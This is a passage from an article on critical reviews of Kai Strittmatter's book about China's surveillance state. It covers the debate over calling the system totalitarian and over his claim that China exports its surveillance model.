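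Strittmatter also heard from many people who liked the cameras. The government tells them that surveillance makes life convenient and safe, and he concedes that a passenger can probably leave a handbag on a Chinese bus without losing it. Timo Daum cites a 2018 MERICS study in which educated, wealthy city dwellers viewed social credit very positively. For Strittmatter, such approval shows that propaganda works, because China has had no public debate about privacy. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who have lived with food scandals and fraud also have their own reasons to want more checks.

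### Is it totalitarian?

In *Networked totalitarianism*, Naughton calls the book the most accessible and best informed account so far of China's move from "networked authoritarianism" to totalitarianism. He says an authoritarian government has relatively limited aims and manages elections and puts the state above individual freedom, while a totalitarian one prohibits opposition parties and tries to control both public and private life. The Shanghai official's hopes are totalitarian by that definition.

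Pelzer thinks Strittmatter goes too far when he falls back on the old theory of totalitarianism and describes China with Nazi-era words such as *Gleichschaltung*, the forcing of every institution into line, and *Blitzkrieg*. Strittmatter himself gives some evidence against the label when he writes that Maoists, nationalists, liberals and admirers of the United States still argue on Chinese forums despite the censors. "Totalitarian" therefore fits the Party's ambitions better than it fits Chinese society. Still, Pelzer finds that many of Strittmatter's apparent exaggerations describe an absurd reality, such as censors blocking the name "Xi Jinping" to prevent criticism of him.

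Pelzer also objects to passages that present Xi's rule as something Chinese tradition anticipated, though he does not think they spoil the book. Such passages are surprising, since Strittmatter attacks the Party's talk of an exotic China in *Chinas neue Macht*. According to Martin, "Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur" itself ends by answering those who explain the dictatorship with thousands of years of tradition. Strittmatter points to Hong Kong and Taiwan, where people who are also Chinese built confident civil societies. He seems to use emperors and the "mandate of heaven" mainly as images, but Pelzer has a point, because a reader could easily take them for an explanation.

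Hewitt, the former fellow student who reviewed the book for The China Project, also praises it as timely and vividly written, but he takes the outburst over Li Wenliang as proof that the state has not yet crushed independent thought.

### Surveillance beyond China

In the last step of his argument, Strittmatter writes that the Party is exporting a "new operating system" for dictatorship and making the world "safe for autocracy". getAbstract's interview with him, *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, also presents the repressive system as a growing export.

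Strittmatter combines several claims that need different evidence. The sale of equipment is easy to establish, and he has concrete cases of pressure on foreign institutions. Martin mentions Apple and the publisher Springer Nature, which accepted Chinese censorship to keep their access to the market. The influence also runs the other way, since Pelzer notes that foreign contractors helped build China's surveillance system.

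The book's broadest claim is that other governments will copy the system itself. But a government that buys Chinese cameras does not also acquire the Communist Party, or the neighbourhood committees that record who broke the rules in Meritown. It may well become better at catching opponents, though it would still lack much of what Strittmatter describes in the first half of the book.

His warning about Europe is partly outdated. He wrote that through Hungary and Greece, China was "practically sitting round the table in Brussels". He also pointed to the "17+1", a group Beijing used to court countries in eastern and southern Europe. Lithuania left the group in 2021, and Estonia and Latvia followed in 2022.

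In a January 2021 NPR interview, Strittmatter said that Europeans and Americans had more reason to fear their own "fatalism" than China, and that they needed to fight for their values and political system. The interview is his last confirmed public statement about AI and surveillance, so his view of the chatbots and the newer Chinese rules is unknown.
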